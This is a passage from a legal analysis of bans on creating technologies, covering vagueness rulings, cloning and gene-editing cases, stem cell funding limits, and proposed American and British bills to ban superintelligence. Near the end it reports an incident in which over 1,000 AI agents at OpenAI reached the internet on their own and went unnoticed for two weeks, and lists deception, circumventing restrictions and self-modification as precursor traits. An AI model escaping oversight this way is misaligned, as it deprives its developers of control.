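Taken literally, that sentence would make every sunset clause invalid. A sunset clause differs because it sets a date, whereas no doctor could have said when amniocentesis stopped being an experiment.

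The state argued that undefined terms gave the law flexibility in a fast-moving field. Williams replied that officials always defend arbitrary enforcement this way. The state also argued that the law punished only intentional violations, but that did not help a doctor who acted in good faith and could not tell which tests counted as experiments. The exception for in vitro fertilisation was no clearer, because it protected the procedure itself but perhaps not an attempt to improve it, for instance by changing the shape of the dish.

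Arizona's law carried a heavier penalty, up to a year and a half in prison. It banned any "experimentation" or "investigation" with tissue from abortions, except for "routine" examinations and some diagnosis. The challengers included patients with Parkinson's disease who wanted fetal tissue transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them at the end of 2000. In *Forbes v. Napolitano*, Judge Schroeder (2001) agreed with the trial judge that the statute failed to establish any "'core' of unquestionably prohibited activities". Arizona objected that doctors could stay safe by doing no tests at all on such tissue. She answered that the exceptions caused the confusion, since a doctor could not tell whether a DNA paternity test was legal.

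The court later softened its statement that a criminal law may not be vague in any of its applications. The amended text, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Forbes v. Napolitano*, says only that judges may strike down a vague law "even if it could conceivably have some valid application". Appeals courts had already struck down similar laws in Louisiana and Utah. A legislature can try again with better wording, and Arizona passed a law in 2016 meant to make the ruling obsolete, according to Arizona State University's *Forbes v. Napolitano*.

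Daar argued in 2003 that the cloning bans of the time were also too vague. That seems right about some of the wording at the edges but wrong about the bans as a whole, because nuclear transfer has a settled meaning. Bans on gain-of-function research are more open to a vagueness challenge because they depend on an experiment's likely results. Florida's ban is helped by its reliance on court orders, since judges tolerate more vagueness when nobody faces prison. A criminal ban on training "frontier" models would come close to the Illinois problem if it set no numerical threshold, because a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a few years.

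### The right to reproduce

The US Constitution contains no general right to make things. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing beer, even for the brewer's own use, without compensating brewery owners. Anyone challenging a creation ban therefore has to rely on a more specific right.

The best argument for a right to clone is that some people have no eggs or sperm, and cloning might be their only way to have a genetically related child. The Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right in 1942 and later protected the decision "whether to bear or beget a child". In *Lifchez*, Williams gave this right as a second reason to strike down the Illinois law. She reasoned that if the Constitution protects a woman who wants to prevent a pregnancy, it must also protect one who needs a medical procedure to start one. Daar extends the argument to cloning. She accepts that its dangers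 matter, but says a ban would substantially infringe a constitutional right once the method is safe.

Opponents answer that copying a person would be a new liberty, separate from the old liberty to have children. New Jersey's highest court held in 1988 that the right to procreate is a right to have natural children, by intercourse or artificial insemination. The law professor Lori Andrews compares cloning to incest, which states may forbid because of the risk to children and the confusion of family roles.

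The opponents' position has become much stronger since Daar wrote. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, it limited unwritten rights to those with deep roots in the nation's history, which cloning lacks. The second half of *Lifchez* also relied heavily on *Roe*, but the ruling on vagueness did not, so it still stands.

A cloning ban could also be challenged under a state constitution. In 2022 Michigan's voters added a right to reproductive freedom that includes infertility care, and the state may limit it only to protect the patient's health. Michigan also bans all cloning of human embryos. A couple could argue that reproductive cloning counts as infertility care. The state could not easily defend the ban by citing the danger to the child, but the danger to the mother would probably be enough to justify it for now. No court has decided whether any constitution protects human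 cloning.

### The right to do research

In 1978 the law professor John Robertson argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech must extend to what speech depends on, including "the production of ideas and information through research". A government that could forbid experiments could suppress a discovery as effectively as one that censored the paper reporting it. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo goes further, describing research that challenges religious or political norms as an act of rebellion. In 2011 the Supreme Court gave this view some support when it treated the creation of information, as well as its spread, as speech.

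The argument against protecting experiments as speech is that an experiment is an act, and it can hurt people whatever the researcher hopes to learn. Governments already restrict research on human subjects and animals. The New Atlantis adds that an act counts as speech only when the person doing it intends to convey a message that the audience is likely to understand. Even then, the government may restrict the act for an important reason unrelated to the message. In 1978 a federal judge in Chicago held that researchers had no fundamental right to experiment on fetuses.

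The Supreme Court has never decided whether there is a right to do research. Opponents of such a right have the better argument when a ban rests on physical danger, but a ban meant to keep people from learning something would be much easier to attack. Most of the bans on cloning and pathogens rest on safety or respect for embryos, though the government's 2026 policy on gain-of-function research also counts harm from the release of dangerous information. That policy is easier to defend than a criminal ban because it only withholds money, and the Court has long held that a government may decline to pay for something it could not forbid.

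### Source code and model training

AI developers can also argue that code is speech, an argument that comes from the disputes over encryption in the 1990s. The American government then treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, and that the licence rules were an unlawful restraint on it. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision has no force as precedent.

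Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may regulate what the code does, and that courts judge such rules by a less demanding test. A year later, another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs.

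On one view, training a model is closer to running a chemical plant than to writing a book about chemistry. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish something that other people could read. A developer who trains a model runs a computation, which may take months in a data centre and produces a file of billions of numbers, called weights. Nobody wrote these numbers, and even experts cannot read them as they read a program. A ban on training would also let everyone go on publishing code and papers about how to do it.

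The developers' strongest reply is that building a printing press is engineering, yet a ban on presses would restrict speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink for a similar reason. Developers also choose what a model learns from and train it to answer in certain ways, which resembles editing. In an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, however, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

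A ban could survive even if training counts as speech, provided the government had an important reason unrelated to expression and the ban did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Fear of losing control of a system would probably meet the first condition. That condition would be harder to meet if the law defined banned models by how well they can persuade people, because the government would then be restricting them for the effect of their words. No appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects training, or weights that a developer never publishes.

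## Who broke the bans, and what the bans prevented

No court appears to have convicted anyone of cloning a human being, and no scientist has produced a confirmed human clone. This could be because scientists obeyed the bans, because someone broke one without getting caught, or because nobody was able or willing to try. A ban prevented cloning only if it deterred someone who was able to clone a person and wanted to.

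A secret violation is hard to rule out, because the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. A cloned child would look like any other child, and only a DNA comparison with the original person would reveal the cloning. But the people who have publicly tried to clone someone all wanted attention, and most announced success they had not achieved.

### Announcements without babies

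The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Clonaid's laboratory in spring 2001, before the company claimed in December 2002 to have produced a cloned baby. The laboratory was a rented room in a former high school in Nitro, West Virginia. Mark Hunt, a former state legislator, had bought the equipment because he wanted to clone his son, who had died at ten months. The equipment was modern, but the research records were poor, and the work consisted of a graduate student extracting eggs from slaughterhouse cow ovaries. Hunt agreed not to clone his son in the United States, and the FDA ended the project without going to court.

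Clonaid's chief executive, Brigitte Boisselier, then claimed that a cloned girl called Eve had been born outside the United States, but she showed neither the child nor a DNA sample. Michael Guillen, a former television science editor, arranged for independent experts to test the family, but Clonaid withdrew its offer to allow the tests. Meanwhile, a Florida lawyer, Bernard Siegel, had asked a county court to appoint a guardian for the child. Boisselier testified that Eve was in Israel, and the judge dismissed the case because a Florida court had no jurisdiction there. Clonaid could also use the lawsuit as an excuse, saying that the parents refused the tests for fear of losing their baby.

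Prosecutors would have needed to prove that a clone existed and that someone had placed the embryo in a womb in a country where that was illegal. Israel banned reproductive cloning in 1999, but Clonaid never said where it had done the work. When the company announced a second baby, born to a Dutch couple, a Dutch health ministry official said that the Netherlands prohibited human cloning but not the birth of a clone. By March 2004 Clonaid was claiming 13 babies. Sealed court documents obtained by a newspaper showed that it had two employees and no board of directors.

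Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori of Italy and Panayiotis Zavos of Kentucky, announced in January 2001 that they would clone babies for infertile couples. Antinori claimed in 2002 that a patient was pregnant with a clone, but never presented a child. Zavos said in January 2004 that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman, and a few weeks later that she was not pregnant. In 2009 he said he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, including women from Britain and the United States, and that none had a viable pregnancy. He kept the location of his laboratory secret, and Britain's 2001 ban did not apply to transfers abroad.

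Zavos explained his motives in a 2020 interview published in *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out* (Vaughn 2026). He said that people with no testes or ovaries could have a biological child by cloning themselves. If his account is true, he is the best evidence that someone was willing to break the taboo. He avoided the bans by working where they did not apply, but his attempts still failed.

### The South Korean fraud

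Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University reported in 2004 that his team had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 that it had made 11 more cell lines matched to patients. A former member of the team tipped off television journalists, and readers noticed duplicated photographs in the second paper. By January 2006 a university panel had found that both reports were fabricated. The team had said it used 427 eggs for the two papers, but the panel found that it had collected more than 2,000.

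South Korea's bioethics law, in force since January 2005, banned reproductive cloning and trade in eggs but allowed research cloning under licence. Hwang Woo-suk did not break it by faking a cloned cell line, but in 2009 a court convicted him of embezzling research money and buying eggs illegally, and gave him a suspended sentence.

Hwang's case is useful evidence of how difficult human cloning is. He had government money, a skilled team, a favorable law and many more eggs than a secret clinic could expect to collect, yet he did not obtain a single cloned human cell line.

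### He Jiankui

China has punished scientists for making another forbidden kind of baby, one with edited genes. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, wanted to create children who would resist HIV. He recruited couples in which the husband had the virus. His team edited the couples' embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018. Doctors called the experiment needless because clinics could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm.

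A 2003 Chinese health ministry rule banned altering the genes of embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty. The team evaded the existing checks by forging an ethics committee's approval. It also had other people take the husbands' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred men with HIV from receiving fertility treatment.

A journalist, not an inspector, exposed the experiment. He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans or the pregnancy, and at least one had objected, but none went public. On 25 November 2018 Antonio Regalado reported that he had found the trial in China's online register of clinical trials. Within hours He Jiankui announced the births in online videos, and three days later he defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong.

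In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. It fined He 3 million yuan, about $430,000, and sentenced him to three years in prison, the maximum for that crime unless the defendants had seriously harmed a patient's health. Prosecutors had to use this charge because creating a gene-edited child was not a crime in China. The court also confirmed that a third edited baby had been born.

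Since 1 March 2021, China's criminal code has made it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the circumstances are especially serious. The offence does not cover laboratory work on embryos.

### A penalty under a funding condition

The American government has also punished EcoHealth Alliance, a research group based in New York, over its reporting on altered viruses. The group passed federal grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its grant required it to tell the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at once if an altered bat coronavirus grew much faster than the original.

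In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had disclosed the data in 2018. EcoHealth also filed a progress report almost two years late, and an inspector general criticised the NIH for not following up on it. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years.

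The penalty came years after the experiment, and the main evidence was EcoHealth's own paperwork. The 2026 policy still depends largely on scientists' own reports.

### From cloned embryos to cloned monkeys

In 2013 a team in Oregon derived stem cell lines from cloned human embryos, which Hwang had claimed to do. *Human embryonic stem cells derived by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2013), by Masahito Tachibana, Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues, describes a method that needed as few as two high-quality eggs to produce a cell line. According to Alzforum's *Scientists Create Human Stem Cells by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, the team first refined the technique on macaque monkeys, using caffeine to stop the egg from maturing too soon, then derived four human lines from fetal skin cells. In 2014 other teams repeated the work with cells from adults.

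The method also works with frozen eggs. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* reports a 2020 experiment that used 11 thawed eggs and skin cells from a woman with an eye disease. All 11 began to divide, three reached the eight-cell stage, and one became a blastocyst and yielded a cell line. Fertility clinics transfer embryos at the blastocyst stage, so since 2013 a few laboratories have been able to make a cloned human embryo that a doctor could place in a womb, though nobody knows how often one would survive there.

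Monkeys are the closest comparison. Mitalipov's laboratory had tried for years to clone one and failed. In January 2018 a Chinese team announced Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the first primates cloned by the "Dolly" method (Scientific American, *First Primate Clones Produced Using the “Dolly” Method*). In 2019 the same laboratory, in Shanghai, cloned a gene-edited monkey, this time using cells from a 16-month-old animal. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reported 16 pregnancies and five births. The group next worked on the rhesus monkey, which earlier attempts had failed to clone, and published its results in 2024.

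| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Embryos per live birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cells from a fetus | 79 | 21 | 2 | 40 |
| 2018, cells from an adult | 181 | 42 | 2, both soon died | 91 |
| 2019, cells from a young adult | 325 | 65 | 5 | 65 |
| 2024, rhesus monkey, usual method | 484 | 96 | 1, died within a day | 484 |
| 2024, rhesus monkey, new method | 11 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

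In total, the laboratory transferred 1,080 embryos to 231 surrogates and reported eight surviving monkeys. If human embryos behaved like monkey embryos, a cloner would need 65 embryos and 13 women for each baby at the 2019 rate.

The last row rests on a single birth and leaves out most of the losses, so the method was less successful than it appears there. Cloned monkeys often die because the placenta develops badly, and about half of the cloned fetuses that the laboratory lost had died by day 60 of pregnancy. To give the clone a healthier placenta, the team took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, and put them into a fertilised embryo whose own inner cells it had removed. The fertilised embryo then supplied most of the placenta. The team started with 113 cloned embryos, got 11 that it could transfer, and produced one healthy male, a success rate of one in 113. He had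 lived for more than two years when the paper appeared.

It would also be unclear whether the wording of some bans covers the new method. Under Britain's 2001 offence, since replaced, a defendant could have made the same argument as for reprogrammed cells in a helper embryo, because the embryo placed in the womb is partly a fertilised one.

Cloning has not yet produced a live birth in other primates. *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, a 2025 paper on marmosets, reports that 14.5 percent of cloned embryos made from skin-type cells became blastocysts, which the team used to derive stem cells. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, concluded from the monkey results that cloning people would be "extraordinarily difficult and ethically unjustifiable".

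### Reprogrammed cells and the demand for cloning

Scientists had wanted cloned human embryos mainly for stem cells that matched a patient. In November 2007, teams in Japan and the United States made such cells by reprogramming human skin cells. Ian Wilmut, who held a British licence for research cloning and had led the team that cloned Dolly, said that month that he would switch to reprogramming.

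Reprogramming removed several obstacles. Laboratories no longer had to recruit women to provide eggs, and in the United States the Dickey-Wicker amendment did not apply, so the NIH could fund the work. By 2013 cloning had become the alternative method, and The Scientist's *New Stem Cells on the Block* presented the Oregon result as "a viable alternative" to reprogrammed cells. More recently, *Derivation of Embryonic Stem Cells from an Endangered Cattle Breed* noted that research on cloned stem cells declined after reprogramming arrived. It also noted that reprogramming often adds foreign genes to the cells and can be incomplete.

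This change probably did more than any ban to reduce the number of people who can clone a human embryo. Researchers who might have spent ten years perfecting nuclear transfer on human eggs learned other methods instead. The change also made the dispute that had blocked a ban in Congress and at the United Nations less important in practice, although neither body later passed the narrow ban on cloning babies.

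### Why there is no known human clone

Until 2013, the difficulty of cloning alone explains the absence of human clones. Hwang's failure with more than 2,000 eggs makes Clonaid's claim of five births by February 2003 very hard to believe. Zavos's failure with 11 embryos is also unsurprising. Even at the success rate of the 2019 monkey experiment, which used methods he did not have, he would have had about a one in six chance of a birth.

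Law cannot have been the main obstacle in those years, because cloners had plenty of places to work without risking prison, as Clonaid and Zavos understood. Bans did make respectable universities and clinics in the countries that passed them unwilling to be involved, but most would have refused anyway.

Danger is harder to separate from difficulty, since both show up as lost pregnancies. The difference matters because danger deters only people who care about the patient. He Jiankui did not wait for evidence that editing was safe, but his technique was much easier than cloning. It required an ordinary fertility clinic, a few couples and an injection into each fertilised egg. It produced three children from two pregnancies, about three years after scientists first reported editing human embryos. Scientists had cloned human blastocysts by 2013, but 13 years later nobody has shown a cloned baby.

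The contrast suggests that a rule without a criminal penalty will not stop everyone once the technique is easy. It also shows that a ban is easier to enforce when the technique is difficult. At the 2019 success rate, a secret cloner would have to find 13 women willing to carry embryos, see most of their pregnancies fail, and keep all of them quiet. Someone editing embryos has to keep far fewer people quiet, yet even He Jiankui's secret lasted only until his own clinical trial registration became public.

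Demand for human clones exists but seems small. Hunt spent heavily hoping to replace a dead child, and companies have cloned hundreds of dogs for owners who wanted to replace a pet. But most infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and since the 1990s doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which helps many men who once had no chance of a genetic child. Cloning is the only option for few people, though a safe method might attract more of them.

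On this evidence, the bans have prevented few if any cloned babies so far. They should matter more if the methods used to clone monkeys improve, because safety risks and difficulty will then deter fewer people. Gene editing offers a partial test of whether official opposition can stop a scientist. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. He had the skill and wanted to proceed, so the ministry's opposition was probably what stopped him.

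### What the stem cell limits did to American research

Restrictions can also reduce research that legislators never meant to stop. The best measurement of this effect comes from a funding condition. In August 2001, President George W. Bush decided that the federal government would fund embryonic stem cell research only on lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much American research fell as a result.

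They started from 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the American and foreign papers that cited them each year up to 2007. Other countries were catching up in most sciences, so they made the same count for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as a comparison. Both fields had their breakthrough in the United States in 1998 and spread abroad at similar rates before 2001, but Bush's rule did not affect RNA interference. If the American position weakened more in stem cells than in RNA interference, they attributed the difference to the change in policy.

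American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 and about 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the researchers could no longer distinguish American output from the level the comparison predicted.

The 25 leading American universities lost about a third of their expected output on average but had nearly caught up after 2003, while other institutions lost 46 percent and recovered only partly. Furman and colleagues attribute the difference to private money. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, though it had to keep the work physically separate from anything federally funded. American scientists who worked with foreign partners also did better. Their joint papers fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State programmes such as California's came too late to have started the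 recovery.

The estimate has weaknesses. The fall began in 2001, while scientists were still waiting for Bush's decision, so uncertainty may have done as much harm as the rule itself. The estimate also relies on citations of 16 papers, so it misses research that went in new directions. When Furman and colleagues instead compared human embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They think some scientists switched to animal or adult cells, in which case the United States lost less stem cell research overall than the main estimate suggests.

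A criminal ban would probably have done more lasting damage, because Harvard's solution would have been illegal. Even a funding condition may do lasting harm in a field with few rich donors. Embryonic stem cell research attracted philanthropists who hoped for cures, but the tuberculosis projects that the NIH suspended in 2025 are unlikely to attract similar support.

### Companies close to the line

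Since 2025 several companies have worked on projects close to what the bans forbid. R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, California, told Wired in March 2026 that it had raised money to grow monkey "organ sacks" that could not feel, as an alternative to animal testing. Days later MIT Technology Review reported that R3's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones", human bodies that would supply spare parts. R3 named the billionaire Tim Draper among its investors.

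The evidence for the report includes a 2023 letter to stakeholders about "body replacement cloning", signed by Schloendorn, and a session called "Full Body Replacement" that he gave in Boston in September 2025, according to Silicon Canals. The company replied that he had never made a statement about "non-sentient human clones" and that claims of a plan to create human clones were "categorically false". It later said it worked with microscopic structures in cell culture, not live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) pointed out that this statement did not address whether the press reports were accurate.

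Talking about such a plan does not break any cloning law. If someone in California tried to carry it out with a surrogate mother, the state's ban on using nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy would probably apply, though a defendant might argue that a body without a working brain is not a human being. The federal law against fetus farming would cover tissue taken before birth. An artificial womb would be a harder case, as Baroness Knight warned in 2001, because there would be no pregnancy.

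Renewal Bio, an Israeli company, works with embryo models instead of nuclear transfer. Its co-founder, Jacob Hanna, leads a team at the Weizmann Institute of Science that develops the models, according to MIT Technology Review's *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025). The company hopes to use them to produce youthful tissue for patients. The legal status of embryo models is unsettled, and models made from a patient's own cells would also raise the question of whether cloning laws apply, because they would carry the patient's genes.

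Investors are also funding work on heritable gene editing. In 2025 Preventive, an American company, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely. It says it will not start a pregnancy unless the research shows that the editing is safe. The annual rider on the FDA's budget rules out a trial in the United States, so a company that wanted to run one would have to persuade Congress to drop the rider or find a country that allowed the trial.

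## The bills to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a short call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which a draft of Sanders' data centre bill later quoted. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In 2023 the institute had asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but the leading laboratories did not.

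The 2025 statement proposed a moratorium that would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Within a year, legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills that would ban superintelligence with no end date. Both bills would also restrict precursors, meaning the capabilities, resources and research aims that might lead to it.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, ban any system with a trait that could lead to it, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules.

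Accounts of how the bill defines superintelligence differ. Under the summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill, a system need only "match" human performance. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report by a journalist who had an advance copy, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". A model only as good as a competent professional would be illegal under the summary but might be legal under the news reports' wording. In every account, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

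The ban on precursors covers far more. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The most important for AI companies is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the six, and deployment includes use inside the company that made it.

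The words "possess" and "fund" are unusually broad for a ban on creating a technology. Most cloning bans punish the person who does the work, but this one could also apply to an investor or to someone who only keeps a copy of a forbidden model.

Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set its rules, a licensing system would replace the pause. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

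The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. If the bill required intent, a company could defend itself by saying it had hoped its model would be harmless. But developers cannot be sure before training which abilities a model will have, so a researcher could face prison for ignoring the chance that a model would have a trait that could lead to superintelligence.

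The maximum sentence would be 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

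The bill that Sobel introduced seems to follow the group's May draft closely. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition, which matches the draft except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The report also describes restrictions on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek a global ban, all of which are in the draft. The finer details below come from the draft, and some may have changed.

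ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do and does not mention human intelligence. The definition covers any AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would therefore allow a system that surpassed every living scientist if it lacked these abilities, but ban a much narrower system that could disable the country's defences.

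The definition also doesn't require a system to act autonomously. An earlier amendment on an AI "kill switch", described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability. Because the new definition lacks the word "autonomously", a hacking tool that helped a hostile state get past the intelligence services could arguably count as superintelligence, even if a person directed every step.

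Most of the draft deals with precursors to superintelligence, since waiting until it exists would be too late. Large suppliers of computing power for AI would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power they use and, where known, what they use it for. They would also have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law.

Four skills also count as precursors, but only when a system can exercise them without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. The draft would require developers to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour in training, but it would not ban models that already have them.

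Automated AI research is a separate offence with the same maximum penalty as building superintelligence. It means trying to get AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A laboratory could still use AI to write code and run experiments if a person specified or approved the aims and methods before each important stage. This gives developers a clear way to comply, but the rule could be evaded. A manager who approved a hundred proposals an hour would meet the literal requirement without supervising much.

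Recklessness is also enough for guilt in the British draft, which would make it easier to prove. Courts would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills. Breaking the rules on precautions would normally be enough to establish reckless disregard. A developer charged with an intentional offence could not cite the benefits of the work or a voluntary safety code as a defence.

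An individual could go to prison for life, whereas Britain's 2001 offence of implanting a cloned embryo had a maximum of ten years. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. After a conviction, the court would have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the model's weights, training data and specialised hardware.

Inspectors could enter company premises and test a model without letting the company watch or keep the results. That would make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test. If ministers thought a precursor skill was becoming dangerous, they could order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

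The offences apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it could commit an offence even if it trained the model in an American data centre.

The draft also has weaknesses that a committee would need to fix. The precursor skills and automated research count only once the Home Secretary has described them in regulations, and there is no deadline for this, so a government that disliked the Act could delay. Ministers would have six months to create a scheme for developers to report accidental breaches, but the offences would begin after three months. The provision that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about the minister's duty to review them.

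### A threshold instead of a ban

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, took a different approach a year earlier with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require companies to put any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations through government testing before deploying it.

The testing programme would be in the Department of Energy, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Congress Docket, it would include classified tests in which experts try to defeat a model's safeguards, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* adds that the programme would start within 90 days and end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, and nationalisation would be among the options.

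Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 1.2 million days to do 10^26 operations. A company with 11,600 of these chips could do it in 100 days if they all ran at full speed. In practice it would need more chips, because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

Developers can estimate the number of operations used to train a model in advance, and inspectors can check it afterwards, so a limit on that number gives a much clearer warning than the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence. Other lawmakers have used the same kind of test. California's 2025 law on frontier models also applies above 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25.

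The weakness of a computing-power threshold is that it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, so each year a fixed threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models while still covering old ones that have become ordinary. This is tolerable in a testing requirement, where a mistake means an unnecessary test or a missed one. A criminal ban with the same threshold would imprison people for exceeding a number that may no longer have much to do with danger.

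### Today's models under each definition

Suppose all these texts had taken effect in December 2026, when the leading public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

A prosecutor could plausibly say that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 met the test of ability in the summary's definition, because they match people across a broad range of tasks. In November, ARC Prize, which sets puzzles that people find easy and computers find hard, verified a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra, though with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same month, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had done 41.3 percent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The word "exceed" makes the case harder, since professionals did better on most of the freelance projects. A court would also have to decide whether to compare a model with an average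 person or with the best expert in each field.

The precursor ban is much easier to apply. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as traits of a precursor, and either would be enough. Reason also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that "automate" it.

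Under the British definition, the three models are probably legal. The strongest evidence against this is an incident cited by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages before OpenAI noticed nearly two weeks later. But those agents evaded a company, and the definition concerns the army, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The companies' next models would be at greater legal risk than their current ones, because a company would commit an offence if it trained a model to be better at hacking and did not take the prescribed precautions.

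Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, but all three models almost certainly passed 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, had already used several times that amount.

| Text | Test | Result for the three models |
|---|---|---|
| American bill, sponsors' summary | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | Arguably banned |
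| American bill, as news reports describe it | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Probably legal on this test alone |
| American bill, precursors | Displays any one of six traits | Banned, on the sponsors' own description |
| British draft, superintelligence | Can seriously damage national security by defeating the state's forces | Probably legal |
| British draft, precursor skills | Training materially improves one of four skills | Existing models legal; their successors at risk |
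| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 training operations | Legal after government testing |

### Two objections and the sponsors' replies

Del Schlangen argues in the Reason article that the American bill would criminalise AI that frontier laboratories have already developed, by its sponsors' account. The third row of the table supports this. Someone who voted for the bill expecting to forbid a future machine would also be forbidding products people now use at work.

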